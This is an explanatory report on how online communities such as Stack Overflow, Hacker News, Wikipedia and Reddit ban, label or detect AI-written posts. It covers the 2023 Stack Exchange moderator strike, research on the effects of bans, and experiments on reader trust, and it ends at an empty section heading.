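
Most large social media sites let people post AI-written text as long as it doesn't break their other rules. Communities that care most about accuracy, or about people talking to each other, often have stricter rules. Stack Overflow, the technology forum Hacker News and several editions of Wikipedia ban most AI-written text. These bans are hard to enforce because volunteers have to decide whether AI wrote a post. In 2023, a disagreement over how sure they must be led many of Stack Exchange's moderators to strike.

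### What the rules require

| Type of rule | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Hacker News prohibits comments that AI wrote or edited | March 2026 |
| Ban with exceptions | English Wikipedia prohibits AI-written article text, but editors may use AI for copyediting and translation under certain conditions | March 2026 |
| Disclosure | LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, lets members include unedited AI output if they label it | 2025 |
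| Platform label | Reddit puts an "App" label on accounts that use automation in ways it permits | March 2026 |
| Proof of being human | Reddit asks accounts that behave like bots to show that a person is behind them | March 2026 |
| No rule | Reddit has no site-wide rule against AI-written posts | As of March 2026 |

Hacker News tells members in its guidelines not to post "generated comments or AI-edited comments" because the site "is for conversation between humans". AIToolly (2026), a news aggregator, dates the rule to 11 March 2026, but a moderator who posts as dang wrote in 2025 that the site had never allowed generated comments, even before ChatGPT. The moderator was reluctant to add this to the guidelines because the technology was changing quickly and members were handling the problem well. The written rule also covers editing, so a member who asks a chatbot to improve the English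 of a comment now breaks it.

Disclosure rules leave more room for AI text. LessWrong lets authors who used a chatbot for research attach the conversation in a labelled, collapsed section. The rest of the post must make sense without that section, and if it does, the author doesn't need to check or edit the AI's text.

### How common the rules are

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected what 40 popular social media platforms said about AI-generated content between April and June 2025. They included text, images, video and work that people made with AI's help. Of the platforms, 27 explained how they dealt with such content.

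The most common approach, taken by 25 platforms, was to apply existing rules to AI-generated content. For example, a site that prohibits impersonation would state that this includes impersonation using AI. Eighteen platforms asked users to disclose AI-generated content or added labels themselves, and six limited how people could earn money from it. Only five restricted AI-generated content that was otherwise acceptable, for reasons such as its quality or ownership.

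Even similar rules can cover different content. Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content. TikTok's definition includes anything that machine learning has generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A drawing retouched with AI would count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

The companies also have reasons not to ban AI. Seventeen of the 40 offered their users AI tools, mostly for making content, and Quora posts AI-written answers to some of its members' questions. This may help explain why many of the strictest rules come from volunteers. But Gao and colleagues studied what companies published, and a company may not enforce its rules as it describes them.

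Reddit lets each subreddit write its own rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They used a language model to find the rules about AI, after checking its decisions against those of human coders. Among subreddits in both collections, the share with an AI rule more than doubled, but only to 1.2%.

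That figure is low partly because most small subreddits have no written rules. Of the 307,543 English-language subreddits in the November 2024 data, 99,969 had published rules, and 4,251 of those (4.3%) had a rule about AI. The share was 17% among the largest 1% of subreddits, so a typical Reddit user was much more likely to encounter an AI rule than the 1.2% suggests.

AI rules were most common in subreddits about art and celebrities, and less common in those where people go for support. More of the rules concerned images than text, so fewer subreddits restricted AI-written posts than had any AI rule. Moderators most often justified the rules by citing concerns about quality and authenticity.

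These counts miss unwritten rules. Hacker News would have counted as a forum without an AI rule until March 2026, although its moderators had been removing generated comments for years. Subreddit moderators can likewise remove AI-written posts as spam or low effort. The counts are also two years old, and subreddits may have added many rules since.

### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

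Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, after moderators noticed a sudden increase in low-quality posts. A temporary policy let them immediately suspend offenders for 30 days. On 29 May 2023 the company that runs the Stack Exchange network privately told moderators to stop almost all suspensions for AI use. It explained why in the instructions, which it published in full two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023).

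The company had tested AI detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly flagged 32% of them, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. The error rate rose to around 50% if moderators acted on a post whenever either of two detectors flagged it, and fell to about 12% if they acted only when more than one detector flagged it.

Suppose that AI wrote 50 of every 1,000 posts and the detectors caught all 50. The company's error rates would then give these results:

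| When moderators remove a post | Human-written posts removed (of 950) | AI-written posts removed (of 50) | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 304 | 50 | 86% |
| Either of two detectors flags it | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| Several detectors agree | 114 | 50 | 70% |

Real detectors would miss some of the 50, which would make the last column worse. The company was right that moderators shouldn't remove posts on this evidence alone, but it had measured only the detectors' errors and not how often moderators were wrong. A Stack Overflow moderator replied that detectors had never been the main evidence there, and that most moderators on the site didn't use them.

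The company also argued that moderators were suspending more people than AI use could justify. The suspension rate among frequent answerers had risen from about 0.4% to 6.6% since ChatGPT's release. If each AI user had posted only three answers before a moderator caught them, Stack Overflow would have received at least 330 AI-written answers a week. The company estimated that it received fewer than 100. The argument depends on that estimate, which nobody had a reliable detector to check.

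Suspensions for AI use also varied by country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many as their share of activity would predict, compared with 2.7 times for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States. The company couldn't see users' native languages, so it used country as a rough guide. It blamed the differences on detectors that mistake non-native English for AI writing.

A commenter pointed out that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. This is plausible, since a chatbot is most useful to people who find writing in English difficult. Higher use and biased moderation would produce the same pattern of suspensions, so the country figures alone can't show that the moderators' decisions were biased.

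Under the new instructions, moderators could treat a post as AI-written only if the author admitted it or the text contained an obvious sign of copying from a chatbot, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Moderators could still suspend someone who kept posting bad answers, but they had to give the quality of the answers as the reason, without mentioning AI.

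Many volunteers thought this made the ban meaningless, and the strike began on 5 June 2023. DevClass, a news site for developers, reported that the two main complaints were that moderators could no longer protect the quality of answers and that the company had imposed the policy without proper consultation. The company had also published a milder version of the policy than the one it gave to moderators.

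The company said at first that 11% of the network's moderators had stopped work. Later in June it raised the figure to 22%, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). In the same statement, a vice president said that moderators had summarily suspended people who had posted original questions and answers. On Stack Overflow itself, more than 70% of moderators had joined the strike by 22 June. Spam and unhandled reports piled up, and volunteers switched off a program they had built to catch spam.

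For *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former members, moderators and staff. They found that members had been losing trust in the company for years. In 2019 it removed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others resigned in protest. A former moderator told the researchers that the same dispute over AI probably wouldn't have caused a strike in 2015. During the strike the company also stopped publishing regular copies of the site's data, which gave members another grievance.

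Wu and colleagues recruited some of their interviewees through a chat server that strikers had set up, and held the interviews more than a year after the strike. Their account may therefore lean towards the strikers' view, but it helps explain why a disagreement about evidence turned into a strike.

Stack Exchange and the moderators reached an agreement on 2 August 2023. Moderators could again remove AI-written posts if they found one strong sign or several weak ones. They didn't have to file the evidence each time, but they had to be able to explain a decision if the company asked. In its announcement, Stack Exchange withdrew the earlier policy, and the staff member responsible apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. The company also agreed to warn people who paste text into the answer box and to keep providing access to its data.

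The list of signs is secret. The company was willing to publish it, but the moderators voted against this because people could use it to avoid detection. Someone whose answer a moderator has removed therefore can't check whether the moderator applied the signs correctly, and has to rely on an appeal to the company.

One dissatisfied contributor asked why AI required special proof when the company trusted moderators to recognise spam and vote fraud. But one moderator described the signs as common sense and said the work had gone back to roughly how it was before, apart from the length of suspensions.

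### The German and English Wikipedia bans

German Wikipedia's editors voted 208 to 108 to ban AI-generated content in a ballot that ended on 15 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), the ban covers text that a language model wrote or edited, in articles and on discussion pages. Editors may still use AI to correct spelling and grammar, to do research if they evaluate the results themselves, and to translate articles from other Wikipedia editions if they check the whole translation. They can't use recognisably AI-written text from elsewhere as a source.

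Several opponents argued that such a far-reaching rule should need a two-thirds majority. The ban got 65.8% of the votes, three votes short of that. Other opponents objected that editors had no reliable way to prove that someone had used AI, and warned of endless arguments over suspected cases. One wrote that "without detection methods and procedures, it's not enforceable".

The policy partly allows for this by letting administrators permanently block repeat offenders only when the evidence is very clear. In cases of doubt, they shouldn't block anyone. This protects innocent editors much better than a detector would. It also means the editors most likely to lose their accounts are those who paste a chatbot's reply without reading it.

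English Wikipedia reached its ban in stages. In August 2025 it let administrators quickly delete the most obvious machine-written articles. In November, as Willison (2025) records, it adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. The guideline didn't cover AI-written additions to existing articles. On 20 March 2026 editors closed that gap by prohibiting the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions:

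- Editors may ask a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing. They have to review each suggestion, and the model mustn't add content of its own. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, quotes this condition.
- Editors may use AI to help translate articles into English if they know the source language well enough, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*.

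404 Media and Quartz report the English Wikipedia vote as 40 to 2, while others report 44 to 2. Adair mentions a discussion among more than 40 editors, which fits either count. English Wikipedia settles such questions by discussion, so the total may depend on who counted the comments and when. The English majority was proportionally far larger than the German one, but fewer than 50 editors chose to join the discussion, while 316 people took part in the German ballot.

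Wikipedia's other language editions make their own rules. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, Spanish Wikipedia already prohibited using language models to create or expand articles, without English Wikipedia's allowances for editing and translation. English Wikipedia's article policy doesn't cover discussion pages, but Wiki Education notes that a separate rule bans AI there.

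English Wikipedia's guideline warns editors against acting on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot. In September 2026 the site began to warn people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot, and other editions followed in October. The warning appears before people publish, so it can stop newcomers from breaking a rule they didn't know about. It doesn't catch text that someone has retyped or stripped of the hidden data.

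### Reddit's checks for human users

In March 2026 Reddit announced a system that identifies automated accounts but doesn't judge whether AI wrote a particular post. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, described the new App label and human verification checks in a post on 25 March, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit will ask users to prove they are human only in "rare" cases, when an account shows signs of automated posting. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail the check.

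For now, Reddit users can prove they are human with a passkey or Face ID. A passkey is a login key stored on a phone or computer, typically unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Reddit is also considering outside services that check biometrics or identity documents. Slashdot, a technology news site, lists Sam Altman's World ID as one option. It adds that age-verification laws may require government identification in some places, including Britain and Australia, though Reddit would rather not use it.

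Unlocking a device shows that someone is present, but not that they wrote the post. A person could pass the check and then paste in a chatbot's comment, or verify several accounts. Stronger identity checks would make it harder to verify several accounts, but they could put off people who rely on anonymity to ask about debts or illness. Huffman says that Reddit wants to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, no outside service would learn the user's Reddit name or activity.

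Reddit's checks target networks of automated accounts, such as those behind the spam and influence campaigns that moderators have described. This is consistent with its rules, which permit AI-written posts. If a subreddit wants to ban AI-written text, its moderators still have to identify it themselves.

### The dispute over bans

Supporters of bans argue that chatbots still invent facts and that volunteers don't have time to check everything. A ban lets a moderator remove a post without showing that it is wrong. This matters on Wikipedia, where checking a single article against its sources can take hours.

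Opponents reply that a community should judge the post, regardless of who or what wrote it. Stack Exchange's instructions of May 2023 took this approach. It avoids false accusations of AI use and keeps correct AI-written answers, but moderators have to check each suspect post. Which approach takes less work depends on whether the community finds AI-written text or mistakes easier to recognise. An expert on a programming site may spot a wrong answer at a glance, but an editor on a general encyclopedia often can't spot mistakes that quickly.

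The argument for human conversation doesn't depend on chatbots making mistakes, so Hacker News could ban an excellent AI-written comment for the same reason as a bad one. Better models weaken the case for bans based on accuracy, but not this argument. Some supporters of the German ban similarly argued that Wikipedia could stand out as a project built on human writing.

A ban can also deter people who would never be caught, because some will obey a clear rule. During the Stack Exchange dispute, one contributor argued that the ban had to send a strong enough signal to deter people from posting AI-written answers. But deterrence works best on people who care about the rules. Someone who carefully edits a chatbot's text runs little risk if moderators demand strong evidence, but if moderators accept weak evidence, they will punish more people who wrote their own posts.

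Mistaken enforcement probably harms non-native speakers and autistic people most, because detectors have wrongly flagged their writing more often in some tests. A strict ban also prevents non-native speakers from using AI for help with the language. Under Hacker News's rule, for example, an engineer from Brazil can't have a chatbot correct her comment, even if every idea in it is hers.

The Wikipedia bans allow some kinds of correction, which makes them fairer but harder to enforce. Suppose one editor writes a rough paragraph and asks a chatbot to improve it, while another has the chatbot write the whole paragraph and then claims to have written the first draft. The two edits may look alike. An administrator could ask for the original draft, but people don't always keep drafts, and a chatbot can write a rough one too.

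Disclosure rules avoid some of these problems, because moderators don't have to ban anyone for admitting to using AI. But they rely on honesty, so they mostly identify members who are willing to admit it. If readers ignore or vote down labelled posts, members have a reason to leave the label off.

Some critics of the German ban say it leaves Wikipedia stuck in the past while AI use in education keeps growing. The Wikimedia Foundation is more open to AI than the German editors are. In its 2025–2028 strategy, it treats AI as a tool for research, quality checks, finding errors and fighting vandalism. The two positions still overlap, because the German ban lets editors use AI for research if they evaluate the results themselves. They mainly disagree about whether a language model may write the sentences that readers see.

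## What happened after communities banned AI-written text

Small communities on the Stack Exchange network that banned AI-written text in the winter of 2022–23 seem to have received more questions afterwards, but a smaller share got a good answer quickly. Posting on Stack Overflow fell after its ban, but the ban came within days of ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may explain the fall. Nearly all the evidence comes from that early period, when chatbots were new and much weaker than they are now.

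### Why bans make a natural experiment

Bans are easier to study than ChatGPT's release because each community chose whether and when to introduce one. By April 2023, 18 of Stack Exchange's nearly 180 communities had banned AI-written text. Researchers can use the others, which had the same software and voting system, to estimate what would have happened without a ban.

The bans also began on different dates, which helps separate their effects from those of events that affected all the communities at once, such as the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. A ban should affect a community only from its own starting date.

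A rise in these studies may only mean that a community shrank more slowly than the others. If its questions fell by 10% after its ban and those in similar communities fell by 20%, the estimated effect is a rise of 12.5%.

### More questions and slower answers

Ma and colleagues estimated how likely each community was to introduce a ban, based mainly on its size, age and activity around the time of ChatGPT's release. They then matched 15 communities with bans to 85 similar ones without, and compared them week by week from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023.

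The researchers first checked whether the bans reduced AI-written text. A detector flagged 3.6% of about 230,000 answers. Communities with and without bans had similar shares of flagged answers beforehand, but afterwards the share dropped sharply in those with bans and rose slightly in the others. The bans therefore had some effect, though perhaps less than the drop suggests. Moderators also used detectors, and if they deleted the answers that detectors tend to flag, the remaining answers would look more human whether or not members obeyed the rule.

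After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 14% relative to the other communities (0.130 log points, which Ma and colleagues report as 13%). That is roughly two more questions a week for the typical community in the study, which received about 15. The number of answers per question didn't change.

Ma and colleagues measured answer speed by the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours, because more than 70% of accepted answers arrive by then. They report that this share fell by 3.3%, meaning 3.3 percentage points, which is about a fifth of the 16.3% average.

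In communities outside science and technology, such as those about culture, the arts and professional life, questions rose by 25% and the share with a timely accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. Neither measure clearly changed in the science and technology communities. The estimate for questions there is compatible with anything from a 9% fall to a 24% rise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

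The average effects across all communities depend on how they are estimated. When bans start at different times, the usual regression partly compares communities that ban in March with ones that banned in December, which may still be changing because of their own bans. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, using only communities that hadn't yet introduced a ban for comparison. The average rise in questions shrank to 7% and the fall in timely answers to 2.3 points, and chance could explain both. Outside science and technology, questions still rose by 18% and timely answers still fell by 11.4 points.

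Part of the slowdown may be because answerers did not keep up with the extra questions. Suppose a community receives 100 questions and 20 get a timely accepted answer. If it receives 125 after the ban and answerers still resolve 20 in time, the share falls from 20% to 16%, although nobody has become slower. This would account for 4 of the 6.7 points, and the remaining 2.7 are about the size of the estimate's standard error.

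### AI's reliability and human contact

Ma and colleagues propose reasons for these changes. People may ask more questions after a ban if chatbots answer their kind of question badly, or if they want to hear from another person. Answers may slow down where contributors had been relying on good AI drafts.

To measure reliability, the researchers had ChatGPT answer 1,612 questions, up to ten from each community, that had received an accepted answer before its release. Two people with graduate-level expertise compared ChatGPT's replies with the accepted answers and rated the replies' reliability from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.4. To measure how much members value human contact, the researchers averaged the ratings of the words in each community's questions, using a published list that rates 8,388 English words by how social their meaning is.

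They then split the communities in half on each measure. Figures in brackets aren't statistically significant.

| Communities | Change in questions | Change in share with a timely accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT less reliable | +25% | (−0.5 points) |
| ChatGPT more reliable | (+6%) | −5.1 points |
| More social questions | +12% | (−1.6 points) |
| Less social questions | (+15%) | −6.9 points |

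The results for reliability fit the theory well, but the evidence for human contact is weaker. Questions rose by about the same amount in the more and less social communities, and the 15% rise falls short of significance only because its estimate is less precise. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.40), so there is no sign that a wish for human contact brought in the extra questions. Human contact may matter for speed, since timely answers fell further in the less social communities (p = 0.058).

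The theory is also hard to reconcile with the results from the science and technology communities. Ma and colleagues suggest that bans didn't slow answers there because ChatGPT was too unreliable on technical questions for contributors to depend on it. But questions rose most where ChatGPT was unreliable, so by that reasoning questions should have risen in science and technology too.

The small share of AI-written answers also makes the average fall of 3.3 points hard to explain. The typical question received about one answer, so the detector flagged three or four answers for every 100 questions. Removing them all would have produced that fall only if nearly every one had been a timely accepted answer. The detector probably missed some AI-written answers, though, and people may also have stopped using chatbots to draft answers that they then rewrote.

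A ban may also change what people do by showing them what a community values, even if moderators remove very little. Some evidence for this comes from *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, a study by Fu, Ghose and Huang of two Chinese art sites with opposite policies. Creators became more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated artwork, and less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator. According to an MSI summary of a talk by Fu, the launch cut the supply of content by more than 15%, while the increase after the ban was temporary. If increases after text bans are also temporary, the four months of Stack Exchange data may not be enough to show whether the extra questions lasted.

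After the Stack Exchange bans, questions and answers outside science and technology also became longer, more subjective and more social. Experienced members asked and answered a larger share of the questions. Ma and colleagues think askers brought problems better suited to people, which took longer to answer.

They suggest that sites could label some questions as open to AI-written answers and reserve others for people. This might keep the faster answers without losing the extra questions. But they compared whole communities, so their evidence doesn't show whether askers would trust such labels or answerers would follow them.

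### The ban on Stack Overflow

Wang and Zheng reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data on the same network in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (2024). After the bans, people posted fewer questions and answers, the quality of both fell, and fewer questions were resolved. Ma and colleagues describe the data as dominated by Stack Overflow.

Wang and Zheng used generalized synthetic control. This method estimates the ups and downs shared by communities without a ban, then measures how closely each community with a ban followed them before its ban. It uses this to project what would have happened without the ban.

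There are two proposed explanations for the decline. People may have replaced the AI-written answers with even worse ones of their own, and fewer and poorer answers may then have discouraged people from asking, especially those with good questions. For example, if 90 human answers score 2 each and 10 AI-written answers score 1 each, the average is 1.9. Removing the AI answers should raise it to 2.0. If people write 10 replacements and the average falls to 1.8 instead, the replacements must have scored 0 on average, provided that the original 90 haven't changed. But the average would also fall if some of the best answerers had left, which could happen without a ban.

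In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with r/AskProgramming, a subreddit for programming questions. They too found fewer questions, answers and first-time contributors after the ban. But they differed from the other study on quality, finding that Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on the subreddit, and got more upvotes.

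Both have to separate the effect of the ban from that of ChatGPT's release, which came only days earlier. A projection from the period before the ban contains almost no information about how programmers would react to the chatbot. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that Stack Overflow's steady decline began about eight weeks after the release and seven weeks after the ban. That timing fits the gradual spread of ChatGPT better than a sudden change in the rules.

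The comparison with Reddit also may not separate the effect of the ban from the effect of ChatGPT. Burtch and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow by 15–18% and had no detectable effect on the programming subreddits they studied. If r/AskProgramming followed the same pattern, questions on Stack Overflow would have fallen 15–18% relative to that subreddit even if the ban had done nothing. The loss of newcomers is just as hard to attribute to the ban, since *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports that ChatGPT itself reduced both the number of new users and the share of users who stayed.

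Borwankar and colleagues checked their findings using Italy's temporary nationwide ban on ChatGPT. Italians lost easy access to the chatbot, while Stack Overflow's rule only barred people from posting its answers. The Italian ban is therefore better evidence of how people write without AI than of how a forum's rule affects participation.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 440 people responded to an imagined scenario. When the site in the scenario restricted AI-generated content, participants made more effort to show their knowledge. This could explain the longer answers on Stack Overflow, but so could harder questions, because people took the easy ones to chatbots first.

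### Why the results differ

| Study | Communities with bans | Compared with | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 15 smaller Stack Exchange communities | 85 similar communities | 14% more; 25% more outside science and technology | Same number per question; fewer accepted in time |
| Wang and Zheng | Stack Exchange, mainly Stack Overflow | A projection from communities without bans | Fewer and worse | Fewer and worse |
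| Borwankar and colleagues | Stack Overflow | r/AskProgramming | Fewer | Fewer, but longer and with more upvotes |

Ma and colleagues almost certainly left Stack Overflow out of their matched sample. The busiest community in their data never received more than about 525 questions a week, while Stack Overflow averaged more than 25,000 a week in 2022.

Whether a study counts every site or every question equally can reverse its result. Suppose one site with 25,000 questions a week loses 15% of them, and 14 small sites with nine questions a week each gain 25%. The average change across the 15 sites is a 22% increase, but the total number of questions falls by 15%, because the small sites gain about 32 questions between them and the large one loses 3,750.

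The comparison groups differ as well. Ma and colleagues compared each community with others on the same network that ChatGPT had also affected, which removes much of the chatbot's effect. The projection and the subreddit may remove less of it from the results for Stack Overflow. The ban's effect is also harder to separate from ChatGPT's on Stack Overflow because it had only days of data between ChatGPT's release and its ban, while a community that introduced its ban in February had some weeks.

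These differences could explain the opposite results even if no study made a calculation error. Bans may also affect communities differently. *Regulating AI-Generated Content*, a study of Reddit, reports on its project page that after bans on AI content, posting fell by 23% in informational subreddits and rose by 31% in creative ones. The figures come from 156 subreddits with bans and 587 without. They aren't conclusive, because the project is unfinished and the page gives no margins of error or dates for the bans.

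### Communities that were already in trouble

Communities chose whether and when to ban AI-written text, so changes after a ban may have other causes. Stack Overflow acted after a flood of poor answers, and Lloyd and colleagues found that AI rules were most common in large subreddits and those about art or celebrities. A community that introduces a ban during a bad month may improve afterwards anyway. For example, it might usually receive 20 questions a week, drop to 16 while members are annoyed about AI-written answers, and return to 20 after a ban. Its questions would have risen by 25% even if the ban did nothing.

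Ma and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no clear difference between the two groups in the weeks just before the bans. They got similar results when they compared against communities that banned AI text later, a fairer comparison because those communities probably had similar worries. But the typical community had only about five weeks of data before its ban, and those outside science and technology received about nine questions a week. A temporary dip would be hard to see in so few questions.

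Enforcement also varied, because each community had its own moderators, who combined detectors with their own judgement. The estimates therefore describe the average effect of announcing a ban and enforcing it to an unknown degree. Ma and colleagues' data end before May 2023, when the company told moderators to stop most suspensions for AI use, so the data don't show the effect of much weaker enforcement.

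People can still use chatbots elsewhere even when a community enforces its ban well. Stack Overflow has kept its ban, but people now ask very few questions there. The ban might have slowed the decline in questions or hastened it slightly, but it didn't prevent it.

Chatbots have also improved a great deal since early 2023. If questions rise after a ban only where AI is unreliable, a similar ban today should lead to fewer new questions and should slow answers in more communities. Ma and colleagues warn that the gap between technical and other subjects may shrink as models get better at reasoning.

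### How to test the Wikipedia bans

Researchers could update this evidence by studying the bans that German and English Wikipedia adopted in February and March 2026. Song and colleagues note that AI policies have developed unevenly across language editions, and The Decoder reports that other editions have taken a softer approach than the German one, so researchers could compare editions with and without bans. They would need to choose editions with similar editing trends over several years and allow for Google's AI summaries reaching countries at different times.

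English Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI-written text in stages from August 2025, so the restrictions have no single starting date. Researchers should start their data well before then and look for a change at each step. Comparing only the months just before and after March 2026, when editors adopted the ban, would miss any effect of the earlier rules. The baseline would also be a difficult period, since editors were struggling with AI-related reports at the time, according to 404 Media.

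Researchers would also need a measure of AI use that doesn't depend on how hard editors look for it. A ban gives editors a reason to add more warning tags, so counting tags wouldn't work. It would be better to run the same detector on every edition and measure its false positive rate for each language on text from before ChatGPT. *TSM-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on tasks that Wikipedia editors do, such as writing a new paragraph or making a sentence more neutral. Both bans allow some uses of AI, so a detector that can't distinguish a corrected draft from a generated paragraph would count permitted edits as violations. Researchers would have to save new articles as they appear, since administrators delete some of the worst.

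The most useful outcomes to measure would be the number of new articles, the share of newcomers who keep editing, and the time volunteers spend checking. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) predicts that members will still need to monitor each other's work, so a ban could keep AI text out and still leave editors with a large workload. To measure quality, reviewers could check a random sample of sentences against their sources without knowing which edition or month each came from.

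Only a few Wikipedia editions have bans, which limits how certain the results can be, even with millions of edits. Researchers could apply the same method to each edition without a ban, as if it had introduced one on the same date. If there were 20 such editions and the German edition changed more than any of them, a result that extreme would happen by chance about once in 21 times.

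## Whether readers still trust what they find: experiments, surveys and exposed deceptions

Readers trust a post written with AI's help about as much as one a person wrote alone if they don't know AI was involved. Once they learn or suspect it, they often trust the writer less, and many of their suspicions are wrong. Post counts don't measure trust, so the evidence comes from experiments, surveys and a few deceptions that later came to light.

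### Three kinds of trust

Suppose a runner with a sore knee finds a forum post by someone who claims to have recovered from the same injury in six weeks. The runner may trust the post, believing that the exercises in it work. He may trust that the author is a person who had the injury. He may also trust the forum, expecting other members to correct bad advice.

Each kind of trust can fail without the others. A chatbot's list of knee exercises may be correct even though the chatbot has no experience of injury. A human marketer may invent a recovery to sell a knee brace. Someone who doubts half the posts may keep visiting a forum because other members usually correct the mistakes in their replies.

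Most experiments measure trust in a post, because researchers can show people a text and ask them to rate it. Trust in a site is harder to measure. It affects whether people return, but people may also return to a site they distrust if they have no better alternative.

### Discussion groups with AI tools

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) built a Reddit-like discussion site and, in January 2025, recruited 680 people representative of the US population. Groups of five discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools that ran on GPT-4o. Afterwards, participants said which members of their group they thought had used AI.

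| Tool | What it did | Participants who used it | Participants whom others believed to be using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Answered questions in a side window | 94% | 39% |
| Conversation starter | Suggested ways to begin a reply | 72% | 38% |
| Feedback | Commented on a draft before the person posted it | 75% | 39% |
| Suggested replies | Wrote three replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral | 64% | 44% |
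| None | | | 14% |

People wrote longer comments with every tool. Comments from people with the chat assistant averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 in the groups without AI. The conversation starter spread comments more evenly across the group and made a comment more likely to get a reply. After the discussions, people who had used the chat assistant or the suggested replies were more likely to say that AI would help them take part in online discussions.

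Participants in the chat and conversation-starter groups found other people's comments less informative and of lower quality than participants without AI did. With every tool except the suggested replies, people gave lower ratings to the replies they received. Participants in all four AI conditions also clicked "dislike" more often. The suggested replies may have done better because people like agreement. Participants picked the agreeing reply 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21% of the time.

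The comments may have been worse because they were longer and more generic, but participants may also have marked them down because they expected AI. Nobody told them which comments AI had helped with, but they had the tool themselves and could guess that the others did too. In the chat groups, only 13–16% of comments directly overlapped with the assistant's text, so most of the comments people disliked weren't pasted replies. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking outsiders to rate the comments without knowing which groups had AI.

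Møller and colleagues think AI also lowered the quality of the conversation among people who didn't use it. The evidence for each tool comes from only about 25 groups, whose members influenced each other, so it is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The participants were also paid strangers with no reputation to protect. On a real forum, someone who padded every comment might lose the respect of the other regulars and stop.

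### AI-edited posts without a label

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers rate AI-edited posts when they have no reason to think about AI. The researchers took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b, edit each one in four ways. Each of 214 regular LinkedIn users then rated one original post and edited versions of three others. The researchers didn't mention AI until the participants had finished rating.

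On a five-point scale, participants trusted the edited posts 0.016 points more than the originals. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 points lower to 0.13 points higher, so the study rules out all but a very small average loss of trust. Participants also saw no difference in transparency, or how clearly a post shows the basis for its information.

The kind of editing mattered more. The mildest instruction was "Refine this post", while the strongest also included a request to add an idea the post didn't contain. Readers trusted posts with an added idea 0.23 points more than posts the model had only refined, although the idea came from the model and no author had checked it. Editing can therefore make a post more convincing but less reliable.

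These results are weak evidence about communities where people know each other, because the researchers removed the authors' names, and a colleague's name may affect trust more than the wording does. The edited posts were also 42% longer on average, so many had changed well beyond corrections to spelling or grammar. But they started from a person's draft, and a post that AI wrote from a one-line request might do worse.

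### When readers learn that AI was involved

People who post about a bereavement want sympathy from another person. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), as summarised by Ibrahim and Zaki, found that readers gave a comforting message a lower rating for helpfulness when they knew AI had written it, even though the wording hadn't changed. The lower rating therefore reflects what they think of the source.

A label can also reduce trust in a human writer. Joos and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others (2019) with profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by people. Participants trusted hosts less if a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, but only when participants believed they were reading a mixture of human and AI profiles. Trust didn't fall when they thought AI had written every profile. Most forums now contain such a mixture, so their readers are in the situation where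 trust fell.

Labels don't always have this effect. Li and Yang (2024), also summarised by Joos and colleagues, put AI labels on AI-written misinformation and on human-written text. The labels did not significantly change how accurate or credible people found either.

The results may differ because readers were judging different things. The writer matters to a guest who wants to know whether a host is honest, and to a grieving person who wants to know that someone cares, whereas a factual claim is true or false whoever writes it. If this is right, labels should do more harm in a support forum than on a programming site. But the three experiments differ in many other ways, and none of them compared these two types of community.

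Studies also answer different questions depending on whether they change the text or the label:

| | No label | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text by a person | The usual comparison | Jakesch and others; Li and Yang |
| Text by AI, or edited by it | Joos and colleagues | Yin, Jia and Wakslak; Li and Yang |

Comparing the two rows without labels shows the effect of AI's writing, and comparing the two columns shows the effect of disclosing it. The studies with labels suggest that disclosure sometimes lowers trust, while Joos and colleagues found that AI editing by itself doesn't. A community that asks members to disclose AI use may therefore penalise those who comply but not those who hide it.

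### How well readers recognise AI

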